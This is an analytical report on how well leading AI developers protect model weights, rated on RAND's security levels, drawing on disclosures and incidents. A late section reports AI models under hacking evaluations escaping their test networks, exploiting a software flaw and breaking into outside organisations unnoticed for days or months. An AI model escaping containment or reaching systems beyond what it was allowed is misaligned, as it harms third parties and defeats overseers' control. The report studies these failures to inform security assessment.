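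Rosen's remark slightly favours SL2, because "not even fully" at SL3 rules out the higher reading for both companies. She spoke on the record and knows the subject, but she may have been drawing on the same reviews, in which case she is not a separate source. The remedies she proposed do not show which SL3 controls are missing either. Mehta lists them as isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and reducing employee access to sensitive information. Network isolation is one of the defences against states at the top of RAND's scale. Neuberger's comments are about effort and regulation, not the security level.

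Without internal access, a reviewer can rate a company too low by missing safeguards it keeps secret, or too high by assuming that staff always follow its published policies. Anthropic's objection is therefore a good reason to widen the range around SL3, but not much of a reason to move it upwards. Anthropic knows its own systems best, but the accounts of its reply include no alternative figure. Its August 2026 risk report excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its safeguards are meant to stop. SL3 requires stopping insiders, so that exclusion alone could explain a rating just below SL3.

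Nobody has reported whether OpenAI gave the reviewers any access. If it did, the two ratings are based on different evidence, and a reviewer who had seen OpenAI's weak points but not Anthropic's would have compared the two companies unfairly.

The five placements are hard to compare over time because different people made them, with different definitions, about different groups of companies. The February 2024 estimate put most companies between SL2 and SL3, and the December 2026 estimate put the two leaders at or just below SL3. Taken at face value, these suggest little or no progress in almost three years, although the companies hired many more security staff in that time. Attackers have also become stronger, so a company that is still at SL3 has had to improve its defences to stay there.

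### Scorecards

Some organisations grade AI companies on safety more generally, including some companies that the estimates in the table don't cover. Two of the better-known scorecards show why a low grade can't be treated as a low security level.

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scores companies in categories that include preparation for extreme security, meaning the protection that much more dangerous future models would need. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and the index combines these into an overall grade.

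A preparation score measures plans. Suppose one company is at SL2 and has published a detailed, funded plan to reach SL4 in two years. Another has been at SL3 for years, because its parent company has long guarded other secrets, but has published no plan. The first company deserves the better preparation score, even though it would be easier to steal from.

Most of what goes into the index's overall grade is unrelated to theft. A company can earn a better grade by publishing test results or protecting whistleblowers without making its weights any safer. The grades also do not specify which attackers a company could withstand. The difference between a C and a D does not correspond to any number of security levels, so even a perfect ranking of the companies would leave the size of the gap unknown.

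The rankings do not match the placements well either. In the summer 2025 edition of the index, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Dean's forecast from that spring instead put Google perhaps a level above the other two. Both rankings could be right if Anthropic has the best published safety practices of the three and Google has the most experienced security department. The comparison is a weak test because it covers only three companies and one of the placements is tentative, but it does not support inferring security levels from the grades.

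Scorecards are still useful for finding evidence, because their compilers collect policies, commitments and company answers that an assessor would otherwise have to find separately. A company that has published nothing about protecting its weights is somewhat more likely to protect them badly, since good security takes staff and money and companies like to advertise it. It is hard to say how much more likely, because security departments often keep their practices secret anyway.

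### Missing companies and shared sources

The five assessors place only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two placements, one from Dean and one from the reviews, and Google has one, qualified with "might". Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek comes closest to a placement, because Dean discusses it by name but assigns the number to the fictional DeepCent. None of the five gives a separate level for Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu.

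Published assessments have concentrated on companies near the top, presumably because those have the most capable models and attract the most attention from spies. Assessments of the whole industry describe "most" companies or companies in general, which leaves out the worst-protected developers. This is a serious weakness for an estimate of the gap, which could be anywhere from one level to three even if the placements of OpenAI and Anthropic are accurate.

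The five estimates provide less evidence than their number suggests, even for the leading developers, because they share many sources. RAND defined the scale, spoke to Ladish before his talk and, if Anthropic is right, carried out the reviews in the Financial Times. Dean's polls took place at workshops of FAR.Labs, part of FAR.AI, which published Thiergart's talk. Thiergart assumed that most of her audience had already seen AI 2027, the scenario for which Dean wrote the forecast. These people read each other's work and go to the same events. Someone who cannot inspect a company and has often heard "between SL2 and SL3" will probably give a similar estimate.

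The sources also depend on much the same public documents, especially those of Anthropic, which publishes more than most developers. An error in one widely read risk report could therefore affect several placements. But the overlap is only partial. Thiergart deals with several companies directly, Dean's argument about insiders doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion, and the reviewers presumably looked at more than an essayist would. The overlap is a reason to count the agreement about OpenAI and Anthropic as two or three independent opinions instead of five.

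Most of the assessors (Ladish, Thiergart and Bearman) made their estimates while urging companies or governments to spend more on security, which gave them a reason to describe the present as worse than it is. If this biased them, the leaders may be somewhat better protected than the estimates suggest. The companies have the opposite incentive, since a public rating below SL3 embarrasses a business that sells its models to banks and governments. Even so, in the published accounts of its reply, Anthropic objected to the reviewers' lack of access but did not claim a higher level.

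## What Western developers disclose about their safeguards

Developers know far more about their own security than any outside reviewer, but they choose what to publish. They describe safeguards they have built, promise others for more capable models, and occasionally say which attackers they do not expect to stop. Only safeguards already in place count towards an estimate of a developer's current security. Admissions of weakness usually deserve more trust than claims of strength, because a company has little to gain from inventing a weakness.

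Anthropic publishes far more about its safeguards than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral, enough to assess its security control by control. The other developers' disclosures are sometimes only a sentence long.

### Anthropic's ten controls

A table in an appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists ten "notable" controls on the weights of the company's stronger models, which fall under ASL-3, Anthropic's label for its stronger set of safeguards. The table matches each control to the RAND level it fits best.

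| Control | Nearest RAND level | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems | SL4 | RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit; Anthropic describes "network-level restrictions" |
| A second employee approves access to weights | SL3 | Direct match |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | SL3 | Blocks malware that a gang writes for one target |
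| Walls between networks of different sensitivity | SL3 | A second barrier behind a hacked machine |
| Refusal of privileged operations from unapproved network locations | SL3 | A second barrier behind a stolen login |
| Hardware keys at login | SL2 | A stronger form of the second proof of identity in SL1 |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems holding weights | SL2 | Keeps weights off personal machines |
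| Cloud rules that stop anyone writing weights to outside storage | SL2 | RAND wants weights on servers and every copy tracked |
| Hourly re-login for privileged cloud accounts | SL2 | Shortens the useful life of a stolen login |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | SL2 | Builds on SL1's access log and helps SL2's response staff |

The security levels assigned to the bandwidth, two-person approval and storage controls follow RAND's lists fairly closely. The other levels depend on a judgment about which attacker each control would mostly hinder. Another assessor could move several of them by a level, but could not plausibly move most of them to SL4.

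Anthropic's bandwidth limit is the best candidate for an SL4 control. Its weights run to several terabytes, so a slow connection gives its security team time to notice a theft. Copying two terabytes takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and about six months at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic does not publish its limit, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer. RAND asks for the limit to be enforced in hardware because an attacker who takes over the software that sets it can raise it. A network limit also doesn't prevent someone from physically removing a drive that holds the weights.

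Even a perfect bandwidth limit would not put Anthropic at SL4, which also requires confidential computing, four independent layers of security, and everything in SL1 to SL3. Anthropic's list includes neither confidential computing nor the number of layers. The list covers only "notable" controls, so Anthropic may have controls it didn't list, but an assessor can't give credit for them.

A placement also has to account for areas that the ten controls barely cover. None of them concerns buildings or the vetting of staff or suppliers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a longer list online, dated October 2024, of measures it planned for ASL-3, many of which were already in place at the time. These measures include an insider threat programme, sweeps of its premises for hidden surveillance devices, decoy weight files to catch intruders, and checks on outside software packages before download. Anthropic called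 these plans non-binding, and the ten controls of 2026 cover only some of them.

| Area | What Anthropic describes | Level this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage and access | Two-person approval, storage rules, bandwidth limits | 3, with part of 4 |
| Software and networks | Approved software only, separated networks, hardware keys, central alerts | 3 |
| Buildings and hardware | Physical attacks in its threat analysis; sweeps and break-in tests planned in 2024 | 2, perhaps 3 |
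| Staff | Two-person approval; insider programme planned in 2024; many insiders out of scope | 2 |
| Suppliers | Supply-chain attacks in its threat analysis; software checks and vetted hardware makers planned in 2024 | 2, perhaps 3 |

Under the weakest-area rule, Anthropic is at SL2 with much of SL3 in place. An assessor who cares only about outside gangs could reasonably rate it SL3. Neither reading supports SL4, because Anthropic has disclosed no SL4 controls in four of the five areas. Reviewers in the Financial Times similarly put the company at or just below SL3, though they probably read the same appendix.

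Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which are common audit standards for business customers. Auditors for these standards check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they don't test whether it could stop a criminal syndicate with $1 million.

### How far to trust the list

Anthropic has reasons to keep the list accurate. In version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to keep its practices in line with its risk reports or to track and report the differences. It also promises to show the final, unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who have channels for anonymous complaints, so a false entry would be hard to hide.

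In February, Anthropic blacked out part of its description of two-person approval. By August it had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary named after the document it discusses. A redacted caveat might be a trivial technical exception, or it might let a whole group of staff bypass the rule. Anthropic has a decent reason to hide these details from attackers, but assessors can learn from the list only which controls exist and an upper limit on how well they work.

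Anthropic has a different approval step for its coding assistant, which usually asks an employee before running a command that is not already on the employee's approved list. In the February report, Anthropic admits that this review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Almost all commands are harmless, so people stop reading them carefully. Requests for weight access are presumably rarer and get more attention, but a second approver who has never seen a malicious request may become careless in the same way.

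No outside reviewer has filled this gap in disclosure. Anthropic's policy requires external review only when a report covers models above a certain capability threshold and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August report, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi 2026).

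### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. In the February report, Anthropic names the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover:

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with new attack methods or by recruiting an employee;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, capable of building new attacks on unknown software flaws;
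- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic does not promise to stop "sophisticated" insiders from stealing model weights, although they are the people best placed to do so. It defines these insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. A researcher with no hacking experience qualifies if the job involves running models directly.

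RAND's SL3 covers both cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. Anthropic claims roughly half of it, because it leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for those insiders, and many who tried would fail. But the company says that defending against them and against capable states would take more security investment than it has made so far, which is a fairly direct statement that it is not fully at SL3 and not at SL4.

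The scope of these safeguards also varies by model. As of February, Anthropic kept some weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, a baseline with substantially less protection, so they would be easier to steal. Copies of the stronger models are held in several places. Customers could reach Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic, and Anthropic supplies government versions of some models inside Amazon's classified clouds. Any rating of Anthropic's security has to cover all of these sites.

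Anthropic left the exclusions in place in August, although it had more to lose by then. Its staff had begun relying heavily on Model 2, a system the company had no plans to release, for coding and data generation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes the model as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks. Rivals cannot buy access to such a model, which makes its weights more attractive to steal. Thezvi objects that the company still protects it only at ASL-3, with state attackers out of scope.

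*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher bar of stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods. Anthropic expects this to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, attackers gain from better AI models faster than defenders improve, and weight theft becomes more tempting as developers close easier routes such as distillation.

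Anthropic's claim about other developers is weaker evidence than its admission about itself. It cannot inspect Google's or OpenAI's systems, and a company that falls short has an interest in saying that everyone does. Still, Anthropic hires from its rivals and shares threat information with them, so it is better informed than most outsiders. If the claim is right, no developer has reached SL4, so a gap of more than two levels would require a developer below SL1.

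### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard. On that day it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which it calls a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

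Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputed that the change was minor. Nobody outside the company knows what fraction of its technical staff can access systems that process weights, and he thought the fraction could be high. He also doubted that the exclusion would affect only insiders. A gang that hacks an employee's computer gains much of that employee's access, so a company that cannot stop its own researchers may not be able to stop the gang either.

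His second argument is strong but not conclusive, because several of the ten controls are designed for this situation. A hacker with a stolen login still has to get past the hardware key, approved-device and network location checks, which the real employee passes every morning. The argument is strongest when a gang takes control of the employee's own machine, because those checks help least there.

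Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, made a different charge in November 2025. He argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, in which it had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic ran its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka thought a determined team inside one of those companies could probably get at weights on its own hardware. Jason Clinton, a senior security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for partners, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

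Anthropic seems to have kept to the letter of its policy on insiders, because it changed the wording before the standard applied to any model. It probably could not have met the old wording, since nine months after the change it still described defence against these insiders as beyond what it had achieved. The cloud question is harder to settle from outside because it depends on private contracts and on what a provider's technicians can physically reach. Clinton's reply shows that Anthropic intends the same protection everywhere, but not that the protection would hold against a provider's own engineers.

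Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy. It dropped the lists of required controls, which it found "overly rigid", and the new version governs every model regardless of release date. ASL-3 covered many insiders in April 2025 and far fewer in June, but the change in wording did not itself alter any safeguards. For an assessor, comparing the attackers that each company claims to stop is therefore safer than comparing the names of their standards.

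### Anthropic's promises for stronger models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Alone, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards. It recommends that all developers reach roughly RAND SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends about the same level, plus protection against malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive.

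Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their security while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That worry is reasonable, but it leaves SL4 as a recommendation that has no date and binds no developer.

For automated research, Anthropic's own plan includes "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI models would search for threats. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026 and publishes goals for them in a roadmap. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that these goals are "no hard commitments". The projects can raise Anthropic's security level only once their results are used to protect real model weights.

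On 30 November 2026, Anthropic also announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model, partly for security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is long enough to close known security holes or cut the number of people with access, but too short to install the hardware that SL4 requires. The delay might therefore move Anthropic more firmly into SL3 but not beyond it.

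### OpenAI

OpenAI described several similar controls before Anthropic's risk reports existed. In a June 2024 account of its research systems, it said that access to storage holding research weights needed approval from more than one person. OpenAI used private connections to keep that storage off the open internet and allowed the research network to send data only to approved destinations. A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had added fingerprint checks for some rooms, kept some of its technology on offline computers, and blocked outside connections by default.

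OpenAI's measures look similar to Anthropic's when matched to RAND's levels in the same way. They fall mostly at SL2 and SL3, with some steps towards the isolation that RAND calls for at higher levels. The public record gives no good reason to place either company a level above the other. OpenAI's description is older and less specific, which widens its range of plausible levels in both directions.

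For stronger models, OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which labels dangerous capabilities "High" or "Critical". Under the April 2025 version, a model rated High needed security controls appropriate to that rating, in areas such as access management, supply chains and monitoring. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. The framework did not map either label to a RAND security level.

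In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the upper threshold, critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. A slower release protects the public from misuse, but a thief can steal the weights as soon as training ends. In its disclosures, OpenAI has not listed the attackers it does not expect to stop. Without such a list, an assessor cannot tell whether OpenAI defends against its own researchers better than Anthropic does or has only said less about them.

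### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more openly than the other developers, but the levels it sets are recommendations. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate that research. It treats the levels as goals rather than as RAND's lists of controls.

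These figures are recommendations and don't describe Google's security today. A company may recommend a level below its own for a given capability because it thinks that level is enough, or one above its own because it hopes to get there. Google's advice is also close to Anthropic's. For models that help amateurs with known biological weapons, Anthropic asks the industry for precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is almost RAND's description of SL2, and both companies name SL4 for automated research. The documents therefore don't support inferring a security gap from the SL2 in Google's table and the ASL-3 in Anthropic's policy.

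Google's long record as a target provides better evidence. It disclosed in January 2010 that attackers in China had broken into its network. It then spent years moving its staff to a system that checks the user and the device on each request and gives no special trust to machines inside the office. Google also designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and restricts which code can run on its main systems. In 2022 it bought Mandiant, a firm that investigates state hacking, for $5.4 billion.

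These facts probably raise Google's level in software, networks and hardware. It has less need to trust another company's technicians than a developer that rents all its computers. The facts are weaker evidence about the risk from staff. Google is far larger than Anthropic or OpenAI and has not published how many people can reach Gemini's weights, and one of its engineers spent about a year copying confidential AI files without being stopped. Strong corporate security could put Google a level above the other two, but only if its insider controls are equally good. Otherwise, it could be at the same level as them.

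### Meta, xAI and Mistral

For years, Meta published the weights of its best models, so it had little to protect after each release. In April 2026 it kept the weights of Muse Spark private, so its security now matters in the same way as OpenAI's. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to limit access to high-risk models to a core research team and protect them against hacking and theft. For the most dangerous models, it promised to stop development, restrict access further, and provide security as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta set the level of security according to cost. Meta gave no list of controls comparable to Anthropic's and did not describe its current protection in RAND's terms.

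xAI makes the boldest claim of the group. In its August 2025 framework, the company said it already had enough security to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Read literally, this covers criminal syndicates and perhaps disgruntled employees, which would put xAI at or near SL3. But xAI offered almost nothing to support the claim. Anthropic, which claims protection against a similar group of attackers, also lists ten controls and a set of exceptions.

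An assessor who accepts both companies' claims will find no gap between them. One who gives credit only for described controls will rank xAI last, possibly by two levels. The truth could be anywhere in that range, because a company can easily write a short document whether its security is good or bad. Even so, xAI's lack of detail is slight evidence that its security is weaker.

Mistral, the French developer, has published even less about how it protects its private models. It releases many of its other models openly, and those don't need this protection. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies send the detailed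 documents to regulators, and the public may see only a summary.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company can comply with a vague paragraph. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in documents separate from its main policy, so an assessor who reads only the best-known frameworks may miss relevant disclosures.

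### Staff and spending

Few useful figures exist on security headcount and budgets, which might otherwise make up for the vagueness of these documents. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024. Later that year, the company estimated that ASL-3 security would require about 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. At a company of 3,000 people, that would be 150 to 300 employees.

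A security team can be too small to meet a given security level. RAND's SL2 requires qualified security staff to be available at all times, and keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees. Anthropic's 2022 team could not have done this without outside help. Above that minimum, headcount is a much weaker guide to security. A team of two hundred may spend most of its time on customer accounts, payment fraud and product flaws, with only ten people guarding the weights. A developer that rents computers also relies on the cloud provider's guards and engineers, who are not counted as AI security staff.

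Growth in a security team is ambiguous as well. If a company doubles its security team while tripling its employees and data centres, each defender has more to protect. An OC4 team can also put all its people on the weakest route, while the defenders have to cover every one.

Published spending figures also don't show how much each developer spends on its own defences. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that the industry body allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in nearly three years. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this comes to a little over half a million dollars per company per year, and it pays for shared research and testing. Google alone promised in 2021 to spend $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years, a thousand times as much, but that pledge included work on open-source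 software and other people's security.

A more useful figure would compare the number of people who can reach the weights with the number whose main job is to protect them. Dean assumed that 1,000 people had access. Cutting that to 50 could do more against bribery than hiring another hundred security engineers, with little downside beyond inconveniencing researchers.

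## What security incidents reveal

A company decides what to publish about its safeguards but has much less control over what goes wrong, so intrusions and leaks are a useful check on its disclosures. They are also easy to over-interpret, because even well-protected companies have incidents and the public hears about only some of them.

### How far one incident should move a placement

An incident is evidence for a low security level only if it is more likely at a company on that level than at a company on a higher one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into a calculation. For a company that might be at SL2 or SL3,

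odds of SL2 afterwards = odds of SL2 before × (chance of the incident at SL2 ÷ chance of the incident at SL3).

Cedar is an invented company that an assessor thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being at SL2 and a 40 per cent chance of being at SL3. The probabilities in the table are also invented, and each covers one year.

| What happens at Cedar | Chance at SL2 | Chance at SL3 | Ratio | Revised chance that Cedar is at SL2 |
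|---|---|---|---|---|
| A website error reveals an unreleased product | 40% | 35% | 1.1 | 63% |
| A contractor runs an unreleased model without permission | 30% | 15% | 2 | 75% |
| A criminal gang copies the weights | 10% | 2% | 5 | 88% |
| No contractor runs a model without permission | 70% | 85% | 0.8 | 55% |

In the second row, the odds that Cedar is at SL2 rather than SL3 start at 60 to 40. The incident is twice as likely at SL2, so the odds double to 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance. If a rival is certainly at SL3, the chance of a one-level gap between the two companies rises from 60 to 75 per cent, a modest change for an incident that would make headlines. The website error hardly matters, because careful companies make such errors almost as often as careless ones. Cedar might still be at SL3 even if its weights were stolen, because an SL3 company only has to be likely to stop a gang.

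Likelihood ratios from independent incidents multiply, so two independent contractor incidents would raise the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. The second incident adds little evidence if both came from the same faulty login system, and a second newspaper report of the same event adds none.

### OpenAI's messaging system

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the intrusion among earlier lapses at frontier companies. The New York Times, which first reported it in July 2024, said the intruder had read an online forum where employees discussed new work but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They told staff in April 2023 but decided not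 to tell the public or the FBI. OpenAI has not explained how it noticed the intrusion.

The OpenAI intrusion counts slightly against an SL3 rating, because a company that can stop a crime syndicate should be hard for a lone outsider to get into. However, the separation between the chat system and the weights apparently held, and the hacker took research know-how, which is rated on a separate scale. The breach also happened more than three years ago, and OpenAI has since said that access to weight storage requires approval from several people. The intrusion should therefore barely affect a placement for December 2026.

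### Anthropic in the spring of 2026

Anthropic had three lapses in about five weeks. In March, a wrong setting in its website software made information about Claude Mythos Preview public earlier than intended. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. Neither of these two lapses involved a break-in or exposed weights, and both resemble the first row of Cedar's table. They suggest that Anthropic poorly checks what leaves the company through its publishing systems, which have little to do with where the weights are stored.

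The third lapse is more informative, because outsiders used a model that Anthropic had restricted on security grounds. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. The members share a private Discord channel for gathering information on unreleased models. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic uses for its other models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the guess drew on leaked knowledge of the company's practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training startup Mercor. Members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment.

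Four months later, Anthropic described a vendor breach in its August risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises. The two accounts differ in several details.

| | Press reports in April | Anthropic's report in August |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A private online group with one contractor in it | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
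| How | Guessed the model's address, helped by the contractor's access | Exploited a flaw to get an API key, the password that software uses to reach a model |
| How long | From the announcement until at least 21 April | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two |
| How it came to light | The group showed a news organisation | An outside tip in April |

The two reports probably describe the same incident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, so a group that got in at launch and lost access around 21 April would have had the model for two weeks. The two reported methods are complementary, since using a hidden model requires both its address and a key. The outside tip could have been Bloomberg's request for comment. If the incidents were separate, Anthropic's review of the period up to mid-July would have described a little-known vendor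 breach and omitted the widely reported one, which seems unlikely. The main reason for doubt is that the press described one contractor and Anthropic described several. Even without confirmation from Anthropic, an assessor should count the reports as one incident.

Anthropic says that nobody took weights or customer data, or breached its core networks. The contractors could send questions and read the answers, which is enough for distillation, the harm thezvi considers by far the most likely. So the breach is mainly evidence about suppliers and monitoring. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, but found out only after several weeks, from an outsider.

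The same risk report describes a longer failure on the same contractor platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 outside workers and kept flagged traffic from reaching any review. Vendors vetted these workers, but Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor. The failure was in misuse safeguards, and the workers had no access to weights, but it supports keeping the estimate for Anthropic's suppliers at SL2 rather than the "perhaps 3" that the company's published plans might justify.

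### xAI's leaked key

In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a private API key in code on GitHub. Anyone who found the key could query dozens of private models, including unreleased versions of Grok and models adapted for SpaceX and Tesla, but the key didn't give access to the models' weights. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for leaked passwords, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when the firm contacted xAI's security team. Nobody has shown that an outsider misused it.

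Employees at well-run companies leak keys too, so the leak is weak evidence of poor security. The two-month delay after the first warning is stronger evidence. SL2 calls for a rapid response to incidents, and a company at that level would probably have had its own scanner looking for leaked keys, or at least a rule that staff pass on such warnings. Anthropic fixed a comparable flaw the day it learned of it. The comparison is a little unfair, because xAI's warning went to one employee and may never have reached anyone responsible for acting on it. Still, such a delay is perhaps twice as likely at SL1 as at SL2, and it is consistent with xAI's thin published security claims. In July 2025, Krebs reported another xAI key leaked by a US government employee.

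### Leaks by people with permission

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who copied confidential AI files, began uploading them to a personal account in May 2022, according to US prosecutors. He got past Google's controls by pasting material into a notes application on his work laptop and converting it to PDF files. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023. By then he had founded a company in China, and a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was there. The files described chips and data-centre software but contained no model weights, so the case is only indirect evidence about how Google protects Gemini. Still, a company with excellent defences against outside hackers failed to notice an insider for about 19 months, which is a reason to doubt Dean's forecast of "perhaps 3" for Google.

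Model weights did leak from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024, as mentioned earlier, when recipients posted them online. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating on an internet forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's own systems. Both show the risk of giving copies to other organisations, and they are why a count of stolen frontier weights has to specify theft from the developer.

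### Models that left their test networks

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested for hacking skill had reached real companies over the internet. These incidents are relevant to rating a developer's security because a network that fails to contain a model may also fail to stop a thief from sending data out.

OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took several days to notice the escape, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. In its own report, cited in a letter to Anthropic from the US congressman Casar (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it.

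Anthropic's models did not need to exploit a flaw to reach the internet. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

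The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incidents don't show that its weights were exposed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence in these tests, the configuration of the environment. RAND's SL3 requires two independent layers around the weights. An assessor can reasonably suspect that Anthropic also relied on a single layer elsewhere, but the inference is weak because engineers guard test environments less carefully than their most valuable files.

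The escape at OpenAI is more direct evidence about isolation, because the company had tried to seal the environment and failed. But the escape depended on a new flaw, and SL3 does not require a company to stop every attack of that kind. AISI's August incident with Claude Mythos 5 is not evidence about isolation, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic had already begun a company-wide hardening effort in April. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Evidence from before the summer is therefore slightly out of date. The changes also suggest that some clusters had allowed outgoing traffic by default until 2026. In June 2024, OpenAI described restricting its research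 network to approved destinations, so this is one of the few specific points on which it may have been ahead.

### Why careful companies can look worse

Several of these companies took a long time to notice what had happened.

| Case | Time before the company acted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer's copying | About 19 months from the first upload | Google noticed a later upload |
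| xAI's leaked key | About two months after the first warning | An outside firm found it |
| Contractors using Mythos Preview | Several weeks | An outside tip |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Several days, after signs in late May | Hugging Face announced an attack, and OpenAI later identified its models |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | Up to about three months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
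| Anthropic's fourth test incident | About seven months | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator |

Routine monitoring clearly led to the discovery in only one row, Google's. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply to Congress suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the test incidents. By July's count, Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. These incidents were easy to reconstruct because Anthropic had a transcript of everything its models did, a record that a human thief would not leave.

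A company that never searches its logs has fewer incidents to report, and one that finds a problem may keep quiet. What an assessor observes is a *report* of an incident, so the probability that belongs in the formula is

chance of a report = chance of the incident × chance that anyone detects it × chance that it becomes public.

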